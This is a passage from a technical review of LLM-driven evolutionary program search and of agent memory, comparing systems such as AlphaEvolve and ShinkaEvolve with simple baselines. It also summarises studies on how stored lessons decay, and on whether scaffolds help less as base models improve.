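The scaffold groups programs that score the same on every test input, and picks group i with probability

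P_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where s_i is the group's score and T is a setting called the temperature. If one group scores T higher than another, the scaffold is about 2.7 times as likely to pick it. Within a group, it favours shorter programs.

An archive like this can fill up with near-copies of one decent program. FunSearch therefore splits it into subpopulations, called islands, that evolve separately. Every four hours it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

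AlphaEvolve uses the same loop with stronger models. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that FunSearch evolved functions of up to 20 lines and needed millions of model samples, while AlphaEvolve edits whole files of up to several hundred lines and needs only thousands. Its prompts include the scores and outputs of earlier programs, and it can test new programs in stages so bad ones fail early.

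### Circle packing, step by step

One of AlphaEvolve's problems is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. If circle i has its centre at (x_i, y_i) and radius r_i, the evaluator checks that

r_i ≤ x_i ≤ 1 − r_i,  r_i ≤ y_i ≤ 1 − r_i,  and  d_ij ≥ r_i + r_j

where d_ij is the distance between the centres of circles i and j. If every circle and every pair passes, the score is the sum of the radii.

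Suppose a run starts with a program that puts 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid and fits a 26th into one of the gaps. The 26th has a radius of 0.1 × (√2 − 1) ≈ 0.041, so the program scores 2.541. The model receives this program and a few others, and proposes an edit that moves some centres and computes the best radii for them. With the centres fixed, finding the radii is a linear programming problem, which standard software can solve exactly. If the new program scores higher, it is more likely to become a parent. A later edit might optimise centres and radii together, and another might restart the optimisation from many different arrangements, because small moves alone can stop at a local optimum.

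*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a real run that went roughly this way. The system is open-source, made by Sakana AI, and similar to AlphaEvolve. The run's final program starts with a spiral of circles and alternates numerical optimisation with random moves. It scored 2.63598, compared with 2.63586 for AlphaEvolve and 2.634 for the best result before AlphaEvolve.

ShinkaEvolve needed 150 candidate programs, while earlier systems typically needed thousands. Lange and colleagues credit three features. The system favors parent programs with high scores and few children, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. It discards new programs that are nearly identical to existing ones. It also learns which of several models proposes the most useful edits.

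### What FunSearch and AlphaEvolve found

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three points on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any previously known, though only 4 of 140 runs succeeded.

People contributed a good deal to a related result, in which FunSearch raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with the number of dimensions from 2.2180 to 2.2202. The search first reached 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program, noticed a symmetry and restricted the search to symmetric solutions, which produced about four-fifths of the improvement.

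FunSearch also found a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved the rule on small problems, and its advantage over the standard "best fit" rule grew on larger ones. On the smallest of four test sets, the evolved rule used 5.3% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 5.8% for best fit. On the largest, the excess was 2.5% for the evolved rule and 4.9% for best fit.

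AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. Novikov and colleagues also tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems, and it matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

### Simple baselines with the same budget

These results show that the systems work, but not that they need an archive, islands and careful parent selection. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested this with two much simpler methods. In independent sampling, the model writes many programs from the same prompt, and the best one is kept. In sequential sampling, it writes 20 programs, then another 20 with three programs from the previous batch in the prompt, and so on for ten batches before starting over. The three are picked at random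 from those that ran successfully, regardless of how good they are.

They compared both with ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, using Gemini 2.5 models, the same prompts and a budget of $20 per problem. AlphaEvolve is not public, so its column shows its published results, which probably cost much more than $20 per problem to produce.

| Problem (better direction) | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
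|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
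| Ratio of largest to smallest distance (lower) | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Of the nine problems, ShinkaEvolve beat independent sampling on five and lost on two, and it beat sequential sampling on three and lost on four. All three methods tied on the remaining two problems. So showing the model earlier programs seems to help, but the more elaborate parts of ShinkaEvolve added little. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck may have decided some of the close results. Poor configuration is less likely to explain ShinkaEvolve's results, because they tuned some of its settings and Lange, its lead developer, helped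 with the runs.

The baselines also did well on other kinds of task. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions with a 24-hour limit. The baselines needed an extra step for these competitions, in which the model debugged its code. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve in eight of ten programming contests from ALE-Bench when each method could write 50 programs.

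The contest result is weaker evidence because Gideoni and colleagues reported scores on the public tests, which the methods had also used to pick their best programs. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) rescored programs from such contests on private tests. Two of the four systems examined overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score improved while its private rating fell by 1,610 points.

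### Prompts and problem formulations

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing gives the best known score and includes expert advice, such as placing circles at corners and edges and using an optimisation routine called SLSQP. Lange and colleagues list both techniques among the evolved program's innovations, but the model could have taken them from the prompt.

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this expert prompt and three times with one that contained very little advice. It reached its published score in all three runs with the expert prompt and in one of the three without it. Six runs are too few to rule out chance. If the prompt made no difference and four of the six runs succeeded, those four would include all three expert-prompt runs one time in five. Still, the result casts doubt on the claim that ShinkaEvolve needs fewer samples because of its search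 method, since the systems it was compared with didn't have the same advice.

Advice that helps one method can also hurt another. With the expert prompt, scores fell from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the advice addresses mistakes typical of ShinkaEvolve.

Changing the problem's formulation had a much larger effect than changing the search method. In the uncertainty inequality problem, a program adjusts a function's coefficients to minimize a quantity. AlphaEvolve improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and the three cheaper methods found the same value. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight coefficients instead of four and rescaled the function to avoid numerical errors. For the same $20, all three methods now reached 0.3482, which improved on the old record by about 20 times as much as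 AlphaEvolve had. When they limited the function in another problem, Erdős' minimum overlap problem, to ten steps, all three methods got stuck at 0.3824.

In these experiments, a person chose the formulation and the evaluator, and the search worked within them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months on such choices, refining their goals and finding the constraints and scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

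### Evidence for more elaborate search

The $20 budget may not have given evolution enough time to pay off. On four of the nine problems, none of the three cheap methods reached even the record from before AlphaEvolve. The gap is largest for the kissing number, which is how many equal spheres can touch a central one. In 11 dimensions, the best of the cheap methods found 438, compared with a previous record of 592 and AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve may have a better search method, but it also probably had a larger budget and more expert advice. The comparison also favours AlphaEvolve because all nine problems are ones where it had set a record.

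Some tests do show differences between search methods. In Lange and colleagues' own experiments, ShinkaEvolve's way of choosing which program to edit did better than always editing the best one, and much better than always editing the initial one. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that another open-source system beat both ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, on 6 of 9 problems with matched budgets. Neither result shows that these systems would beat sequential sampling.

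Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 such searches by four systems, each lasting 100 rounds. In the mathematical runs, the best program was typically only six edits away from the initial one, so most rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to it. The most common edits changed numerical settings, but edits that changed the program's structure, made it faster or brought in outside software were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier, even though the archive stored the old programs.

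### Formal proofs at hundreds of dollars per problem

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, provide evidence at larger budgets. Their agents write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks every logical step. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had considered theorem proving unsuitable for FunSearch because a proof is either correct or not, which leaves no score for partial progress. To score partial progress, Tsoukalas and colleagues had a cheaper model compare unfinished proofs and rank them with Elo ratings, as in chess.

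The full agent combined this evolutionary search with AlphaProof, a separate theorem prover. It solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, two of which had been open for 56 years. Each solution cost a few hundred dollars in computation, not counting the money spent on the 344 problems it failed to solve.

They then tried a basic agent on the nine solved problems. It edits a draft proof, reads the compiler's errors and tries again. If it runs out of turns, it adds a comment to the draft on what it learned and starts a new session from there. Copies of this agent work in parallel with no shared archive. Given 100 attempts per problem, the basic agent solved all nine. The full agent cost between a fifth and half as much as the basic agent on two of the hardest problems, but about twice as much on most of the others.

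This suggests that evolutionary search mainly saves money on very hard problems, at least with a strong model and a reliable checker. It doesn't show that the two agents can solve the same problems, because Tsoukalas and colleagues tested the basic agent only on problems the full agent had solved. The basic agent could therefore have matched the full agent's total but not exceeded it.

### A better program or a better agent

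A program database produces a better solution to one problem. The 512-point cap set remains valid, and a company can use the bin-packing rule without calling the model again. But the agent is no better at the next problem, where it starts with only the initial program in its archive.

In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to fill grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible, such that no three rows and three columns have ones at all nine places where they cross. They tried 51 grid sizes and established the exact maximum for three of them for the first time: 116 ones for an 11 × 21 grid, 121 for 11 × 22 and 132 for 12 × 22.

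The system started each grid size with a new program that produced a nearly empty grid. It began the 11 × 22 problem without anything it had found for the almost identical 11 × 21 problem. Bhan and colleagues noticed that several winning programs removed some 1s and then carefully put others back. They suggest that people could develop this into a general method, but the system itself had no way to reuse it.

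Each grid size cost $15 to $30, so this experiment provides little evidence about larger budgets. It also had no simple baseline and used a scoring formula that the researchers had tailored to the problem. They found lower bounds for another 41 open cases, but they knew of no previously published explicit lower bounds for these. The system reached the maximum in only four of the seven cases where it was already known, so some of the new bounds can probably be improved.

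An agent could carry what it learned from one problem to another if it kept its archive or wrote down lessons. ShinkaEvolve regularly summarises what has worked and adds advice to its prompts, but only within a run. *MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines a search over machine-learning programs with a larger memory. After each successful run of a program, the system stores the plan, the result and an analysis, and searches these records before planning the next attempt. It won medals in 65.3% of the competitions in MLE-Bench within 12 hours, half the usual time limit. But these records are specific to the current competition. Its general knowledge is a list of suitable models for each type of task, which the researchers compiled in advance and the agent doesn't update.

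A better program can also improve future agents indirectly. AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the language model it was built on, which may help Google produce a better model later.

### When the evolved program is a scaffold

If the program being improved is itself a scaffold, improving it improves the agent. ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems) searches for better scaffolds, and Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to search for scaffolds that answer mathematics questions. Their best scaffold made seven calls to the model per question. Three produced solutions in different styles, three checked them, and one wrote the final answer. They reported that this scaffold beat majority voting and helped on new questions and with other models.

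Gideoni and colleagues compared scaffolds found by ADAS, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling. Each search tested every scaffold three times on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. On AIME 2025, the best scaffolds all scored more than ten percentage points lower than they had on AIME 2024, and did worse than a simple majority vote over several answers. The majority vote's score fell by only about five points, a drop probably caused by harder questions in 2025.

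Selection inflation could account for much of the rest. By the paper's estimate, reducing the standard deviation of a score to half a point would take more than 60 repetitions of each question. With three repetitions, the standard deviation would be about 0.5 × √(60/3) ≈ 2.2 points. If 50 equally good scaffolds have scores this noisy, the best score will on average be about 2.25 standard deviations, or 5 points, too high. When Gideoni and colleagues tested the winners ten times instead of three, the winners' scores on the 2024 questions fell, and there was no clear difference between ShinkaEvolve's scaffold and the one from independent sampling.

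To fix this, they test every scaffold with few repetitions and then re-test the top 20% with more, which costs about half as much as testing them all thoroughly. They then choose the scaffold whose runs most often beat a run from every other candidate, so that a few lucky runs count for less. With these changes, independent sampling found a scaffold that did better on the 2025 questions than any earlier one. It performed about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, so an assessor already using such a vote would have gained almost nothing from the search.

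## How long the gains last

A store of lessons or skills, unlike the mathematical results that program databases find, can lose its value because the agent keeps adding to it and rewriting it while the tasks and surrounding software change. In some experiments, memory stopped helping within a few hundred tasks, even though the kind of task stayed the same.

### Measuring durability

Retention is how well an agent still does on tasks it has already learned. If A(X, E_t) is its score on a fixed set of old tasks X with the store as it stands at time t, the change since an earlier time s is

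A(X, E_t) − A(X, E_s)

A negative result means that later updates have done damage, which Yu, Yuan and colleagues call capability erosion in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026). The hold rate that Tablan and colleagues reported measures retention only one trial ahead, so it is of little use for judging retention over months.

An agent can also keep gaining on new tasks. To measure this, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, add up its lead over an agent without memory:

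G_t = Σ (S_i with memory − S_i without memory)

where S_i is the score on task i and the sum runs over the first t tasks. If G_t rises in a straight line, memory keeps providing the same benefit. A steepening curve means the agent is still learning, and a falling one means that memory is doing harm.

To find out whether a gain lasts when the environment changes, researchers need scores from before and after the change, such as a new refund policy or a new version of the payment software. Similarly, if a scaffold maintains its memory store by compressing it halfway through a run, researchers need a paired run without the compression to measure how much it hurts performance.

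An agent can fall from its peak and still keep part of its gain. For example, one that rises from 40% to 60% and then falls to 50% has lost half its gain, but it still scores higher than a copy with an empty store.

Most experiments are far shorter than a deployment of several months. Wu and colleagues gave their agents 100 tasks in each environment. One of the longer runs, in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), covered 1,534 database questions. A shop that receives 200 refund requests a day would handle that many in about eight days. Test environments also stay the same unless researchers change them, while a real shop changes its policies, products and software.

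### How a store decays

A scaffold that shortens its notes has to do so before anyone knows which details later tasks will need. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, a benchmark in which a user mentions once that they are loyal to a brand called VelvetEssence. One agent kept a running summary with a word limit. As the summary grew, the line about the brand moved from 40% to 93% of the way down. Between conversations 30 and 35, the summary repeatedly exceeded the limit, and the scaffold cut text from the end, including the line about the brand.

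An agent can confuse similar entries even when none have been lost. Another agent in the same test kept its own list of notes and had recorded VelvetEssence as a shop. When the user asked for their favourite cosmetics brand, it answered "MoonAura", because the only note that mentioned cosmetics was about the user's neighbour.

An agent may also correct one memory without correcting others that depend on it. Suppose the refund shop starts paying all refunds as store credit. The agent updates its note on the policy, but nothing prompts it to change its script that splits refunds between cards. *PACMI* (2026) tests for this with 100 cases in which a second memory depends on the first and a third depends on the second. In the 400 scenarios of *STALE* (2026), a later observation makes an earlier memory false without openly contradicting it, so the agent has to infer that the memory is out of date.

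Skills can break without anyone editing them. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) notes that a skill may stop working when a web service moves to a new address, but may be unaffected when only the service's documentation moves. Its tool, SkillGuard, extracts the assumptions a skill depends on and tests only those. In a check of 49 real skills, at least 86% of the problems it flagged were genuine. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, current systems largely lack proactive checks of this kind.

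A wrong lesson can also produce more wrong lessons. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how an agent makes a new attempt influenced by an error in a stored lesson, then writes a new lesson based on that attempt. The store now contains two records that seem to confirm each other but come from the same mistake. Errors can do damage even if the agent writes nothing new. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) added noise to a driving agent's starting memory and kept that memory fixed, and performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs.

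### AgingBench

Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems in six settings, including a personal assistant and a software project. They planted invented facts in generated conversations. The facts used to measure forgetting all appeared in the first eight of 50 conversations, and later conversations added similar facts about other people. Some other details, such as the user's current coworking space, changed repeatedly. The agent answered the same questions at ten points, and a simple rule compared its answers with the key.

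The table shows accuracy on the unchanging facts after 8 and 50 conversations.

| What the agent can use | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| The full history in its context | 93% → 8% | 100% → 94% |
| A search over the raw history | 95% → 58% | 99% → 62% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 48% → 19% | 90% → 87% |
| A summary that the model keeps consolidating | 52% → 7% | 49% → 2% |

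Accuracy fell by 37 points with both models when the agent searched the raw history, even though that history keeps every fact. As similar facts accumulated, the search more often returned the wrong ones, and a better model doesn't help when the search misses the right passage. With GPT-4o mini, the agent rarely said it didn't know and increasingly gave a fact about someone else, so a user might not notice the decline.

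Systems that were good at keeping facts were often bad at updating them. After 50 conversations, MemoryOS, which keeps old entries, had lost none of the unchanging facts, but with either GPT model it gave an outdated value for at least 85% of the details that had changed. The consolidated summary gave an outdated value 4% to 19% of the time but had lost about 90% of the unchanging facts. Switching to another model to manage the memory after conversation 30 caused some frequently rewritten memories to lose many of their facts but left searchable stores almost unchanged.

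To find out what needs repair, Zhu and colleagues ask the same questions under three conditions. The agent first uses its own store and search. It then gets the relevant entries from its own store without having to search for them, and finally the relevant passages from the original conversations. If accuracy under these conditions is P1, P2 and P3, then

search error = P2 − P1, writing error = P3 − P2, and error in use = 1 − P3

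If the scores were, hypothetically, 60%, 85% and 98%, search would account for 25 percentage points of the error, writing for 13 and use for 2. Two agents that give the same wrong answer may therefore need different fixes. On one question that six systems got wrong, three needed a better search and three needed to store different information.

AgingBench tests whether agents remember facts, not whether experience makes them better at a job. An agent without memory couldn't know the invented facts, so even 58% after 50 conversations is a large gain. Direct questions make recall look better than it would be in ordinary use. Accuracy fell when Zhu and colleagues asked the agent to draft an email to "my current nutritionist" instead of asking for the nutritionist's name.

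### Rewriting the same lessons

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that lessons about how to do a task can decay too. They used 19 ARC-AGI puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved without memory. In these puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids. The model then repeatedly updated a set of lessons from the correct solutions to the same puzzles. After ten rounds, it solved only about 10 of the 19.

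That drop may be exaggerated, because the test used puzzles the model had solved once, some of them by luck. A repeat on 33 puzzles gives a better estimate. Although the lessons came from correct solutions to the same puzzles, GPT-5.4's average score over ten runs fell from 58.5% without memory to 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten.

Zhang and colleagues gave a general coding agent more control over its memory, letting it inspect, revise and delete its own lessons over 400 steps, but this didn't prevent the decline.

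| Model | No memory | Highest score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Picking out the highest score tends to pick a lucky one, which makes the later fall look too large, so comparing the last column with the first is safer. After 400 steps, Claude still scored 8 points higher than it did without memory, GLM scored the same as without memory, and the other two scored 10 points lower.

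Editing existing lessons caused much of the harm. In a separate test with GPT-5.4, the agent scored 43.2% when it could rewrite old lessons, 50.0% when it could only add new ones, and 64.0% when it could add and delete but not rewrite. It scored 70.0% when it could only add lessons and didn't see the old ones while writing, and 76.6% when it kept the original attempts and wrote no lessons.

*SKILL-KD* (2026) describes how reasonable edits can have this effect on a skill library. An agent changes a rule to fit its latest case without access to the earlier cases behind the rule, and each patch moves the rule further towards the newest case. To remedy this, *SKILL-KD* links every rule to the attempts it was based on, so the agent can check them before changing it.

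A single bad entry can lower performance a lot. On the simulated shopping site WebShop, Agent Workflow Memory raised the success rate from 20% to 64% when it drew on 8 past attempts, but with 128 the rate fell back to 20%. One workflow made the agent more likely to keep clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now", and Zhang and colleagues found that deleting it improved the result. Anyone who keeps old copies of a store can also return to an earlier version, if they can tell which was best.

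### How self-grading spreads mistakes

Zhang and colleagues gave the model correct solutions in several of their tests. In real use, an agent often has no answer key, so it has to judge its own attempts, and it approves too many of its mistakes. When Asadolahi and colleagues had models grade their own answers to factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41% and GPT-5.4-mini marked 54%.

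The scaffold stores an approved mistake with the same positive score as a right answer. The agent later finds it, trusts it and makes a similar mistake, which it is likely to approve again. Suppose p is the share of approved records that are wrong, and the agent's error rate is e = e0 + κp, where e0 is its error rate with a clean store and κ measures how strongly bad records affect it. If the agent approves a share l of its wrong answers and a share s of its right ones, the share of wrong records among newly approved ones is

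e·l / (e·l + (1 − e)·s)

Asadolahi and colleagues estimated these quantities for an agent answering questions from BIRD, a benchmark in which each answer is a database query. They found e0 = 32%, κ = 0.38, l = 76% and s = 90%. With a clean store, 28% of the newly approved records would be wrong. If those records then made up the store, the agent's error rate would rise to about 43%, and 39% of the next approved records would be wrong. Repeating the calculation raises the share of wrong records to 43%, then 44%, and it levels off at 45%. The actual share was 42%, so feedback between the store and the agent seems to have added a good deal to the initial grading errors, but the process didn't run out of control. The estimate of κ could be partly due to hard questions, which tend to have both bad records and wrong answers, but this is less of a concern because the relationship held within each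 level of difficulty.

The main experiment used all 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set. For each question, the agent retrieved four similar past attempts and its own verdicts on them. Averaged over two random seeds, its accuracy was 52.4% without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory, and 56.9% with a correction called LUCID.

LUCID withdraws approval from a stored query that crashes, times out or gives different results when repeated. It also withdraws approval if the query returns nothing when the question expects an answer, or searches for a name that isn't in the question and may have come from another record. About 90% of the records it flagged were wrong. The correction added 1.9 points in one run and 3.9 in the other, and both confidence intervals exclude zero.

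Correcting the memory contributed more of the 4.5-point gain (2.9 points) than adding it did (1.6). But the same checks could also help an agent without memory, because it could rewrite any query that crashed. The experiment didn't include such an agent, so it doesn't show how much of the gain an assessor with a good scaffold would already have.

A stronger judge made the stored scores only a little more accurate. On the factual questions, the correlation between stored scores and the truth was 0.22. Regrading the answers with GPT-5.4 raised it to 0.32, because its mistakes overlapped with the original grader's. Checking the answers against retrieved evidence raised it to 0.81.

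### Moving to new kinds of task

Yu and colleagues studied what happens to an agent's old abilities when it adapts to different tasks. In each experiment, they compared ordinary updates with updates designed to preserve what had worked before.

The workflow experiment started with a workflow built for simple customer-service tasks. A model then rewrote the workflow's prompts and steps for up to three rounds, using failures on complex tasks. The workflow accumulated extra checks, some of which rejected valid actions. With GPT-5.1, the rewritten workflow solved 41.8% of the simple tasks, while a protected version, whose prompt reminded the model of the original workflow's goals and constraints, solved 52.8%.

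Both figures come from after the rewriting, so the 11-point difference measures the benefit of the protection, not the amount forgotten. It amounts to only eight of 68 tasks. The protected version also did better on complex tasks (33.4% against 23.9%), so the reminders may have produced a better workflow rather than prevented forgetting.

The losses from skill libraries were small. An agent with room for only 30 skills learned from algebra problems, then geometry, then number theory, and discarded its least-used skills when the library was full. Afterwards it solved 84.3% of the algebra problems with GPT-5 nano, compared with 85.9% when it merged related skills and protected useful ones. With GPT-4o mini, the figures were 82.6% and 84.4%. An agent with a larger library might not have had to discard the algebra skills, though *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) notes that finding the right skill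 often becomes harder once a library contains tens or hundreds of them.

In the memory experiment, agents built up notes on three areas of mathematics and then updated them while working on geometry. Their average score in the three old areas fell from 83.9% to 81.6%. When the scaffold protected notes that had repeatedly proved useful, the score fell only to 83.3%. The 2.3-point drop without this protection is modest, but the agents had learned from only 30 problems in each area.

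Yu and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed a model's weights. After training on two further medical subjects, a small Qwen model scored 29.4% on anatomy, compared with 30.5% when the researchers protected the weights that mattered most for earlier subjects. Their mathematical explanation of forgetting assumes that updates can be arbitrarily small. This is true of weights, so the explanation fits this case best, but it is at best an analogy for deleting a skill or rewriting a note.

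### Gains over a hundred tasks

LLMA-Mem, a memory system from Wu and colleagues, provides some evidence that gains can last. It gives each agent in a team a record of past tasks. After every five tasks, it turns similar successes into reusable procedures, and it tracks how often each procedure works. The teams did 100 tasks each in coding, research and database work, and a model scored both their results and their communication.

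Wu and colleagues report a gain over teams without memory in 11 of 12 combinations of model and environment, averaging about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Their main measure is the mean of the running averages, so early tasks count far more than late ones. With 100 tasks, the first half accounts for 84% of the result. When all tasks count equally, the published averages show a gain in 9 of the 12, with a mean of about 1.4 points.

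The cumulative gain G_t better shows how long gains last. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it reached 167 points in coding and 322 in research after 100 tasks, or about 1.7 and 3.2 points per task. It stayed positive for most of both runs, while two other memory systems ended well below zero. A good memory can therefore still help after that many tasks, although these two results are among the better ones.

The gain also depends on how often the system condenses its records. In coding with Qwen3-32B, teams scored 49.4 when records were condensed every five tasks and 48.0 without memory. At intervals of 2, 10 and 20 tasks, they scored between 45.1 and 47.3, worse than without memory. If Wu and colleagues chose five because it did best on these tasks, that choice inflates the 1.4-point gain.

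### Longer use and changed conditions

An agent can get worse simply because it has been used for longer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, scores fell even though the puzzles stayed the same. In AgingBench, unchanged facts became harder to find as similar ones accumulated. The BIRD agent's store filled with approved mistakes during a single pass through one benchmark. These results are fairly strong evidence that length of use matters, at least for agents that rewrite their lessons or search a growing store.

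It is harder to tell how much a change of task adds to this. When Yu and colleagues moved their agents to geometry, they changed the problems but also updated the notes more times. A third set of notes, updated equally often on more of the old problems, would separate the two effects. Zhang and colleagues came closer to separating them with a sequence of 15 different ScienceWorld tasks. An agent that combined lessons from every task so far finished 203 points behind one that used only lessons from the current task, and many of the combined lessons had become too general. This suggests that varied tasks do extra damage when their lessons are all combined into one set.

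Most studies of changing environments examine whether agents notice that a fact or skill is out of date. Far fewer measure how much of a gain disappears when a company changes its software or policies. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found more research on storing and retrieving information than on correcting, recovering or removing it.

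None of these experiments follows an agent through months of real work. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their conversations are synthetic and that data from deployed agents is needed to confirm the same kinds of decay. The most useful test would run a fixed set of tasks every week with the agent's current store, an early copy of it and an empty one. It would also record the date of every change to the software, policies, mix of requests and store. If only the current store did worse, updates to it would be the likely cause. If the early copy no longer did better than the empty store, its contents would probably be out of date.

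## Whether stronger base models gain less

Memory and scaffolds can also lose value when a better model comes out, because the new model may no longer make the mistakes that the old one's notes and tools prevented. But a better model may also write more useful notes and handle tools that confused the old one, which would increase the gains. There is experimental evidence for both predictions, sometimes from the same experiment.

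### Scaffolds that the next model doesn't need

A model could in principle do much of a scaffold's work itself, such as planning, tracking what is left and checking the result. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) considers the hypothesis that a sufficiently capable model would create these procedures as needed, so a developer's task-specific scaffold would add little.

Results on bug-fixing benchmarks fit the idea that stronger base models gain less fairly well. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared published SWE-bench Verified scores for the same models in different scaffolds. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the full-featured scaffold OpenHands scored 13.6 points higher than the 100-line Mini-SWE-agent. With Claude 4 Sonnet, its lead was 5.5 points. Part of the drop is because the newer model left fewer failures to fix, but the lead also shrank as a share of Mini-SWE-agent's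 failures, from 29% to 16%. With Claude Opus 4.5, the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports scores of 77.6% for OpenHands and 76.8% for Mini-SWE-agent.

Hu and colleagues also ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, using both Mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, a coding agent with many more components. OpenCode's lead over Mini-SWE-agent shrank from 6.0 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. With DeepSeek, OpenCode added little for the weakest model, more for the middle ones and 0.6 points for the strongest. The 3.3-point drop with Qwen is weak evidence by itself. It depends on four scores, and with 300 tasks its standard deviation would be about 5 points if the scores were independent. The standard deviation is probably somewhat smaller here, since all the runs used the same tasks.

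In February 2026, METR tested whether models did worse in its own scaffolds than in the products programmers use. It measured time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in ReAct and in Claude Code with a budget of 8 million tokens, and GPT-5 ran in METR's scaffold Triframe and in OpenAI's Codex with 16 million.

METR then repeated each comparison on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code did better than ReAct in 50.7% of them, and Codex did better than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Claude Code's results hadn't clearly levelled off by the end of its budget, so METR ran it again with 32 million tokens, and its time horizon barely changed.

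This is good evidence that METR wasn't missing a large gain from these two products on its tasks, but much weaker evidence that gains shrink as models improve. METR had already tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025 and seen no major improvement, so there was no large earlier gain to shrink. The products also weren't both more complex than the scaffolds METR compared them with. Codex is a simple loop, while Triframe has one subagent that advises before every action, several that propose actions and several that rate them.

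A moderate difference is still possible. METR's versions of the products were rough, and it thinks small changes, such as a prompt not to give up early, might help moderately. People also normally use these products interactively, but METR's runs had no user, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help.

### Memory for long conversations

*MemoryTax* (Peng, 2026) tested whether a designed memory system still helps once a model can read or search a record by itself. Each model answered 152 questions about one long conversation. The memory systems Mem0 and Zep extract facts before any question arrives. The coding agents Pi and Codex get the raw conversation as a file and search it with their own tools.

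| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in the context | 74% | 92% | 95% |
| Mem0 | 78% | 80% | 95% |
| Zep | 43% | 51% | 87% |
| Pi | 63% | 91% | 99% |
| Codex | 28% | 88% | 98% |

Using Mem0 worked better than giving the model the whole conversation only with GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model. Peng concludes that agent memory is an expensive way to compensate for a weak model. With Claude Opus 5.5, building the Mem0 store cost $25.88, while answering all the questions from the full conversation cost $17.84.

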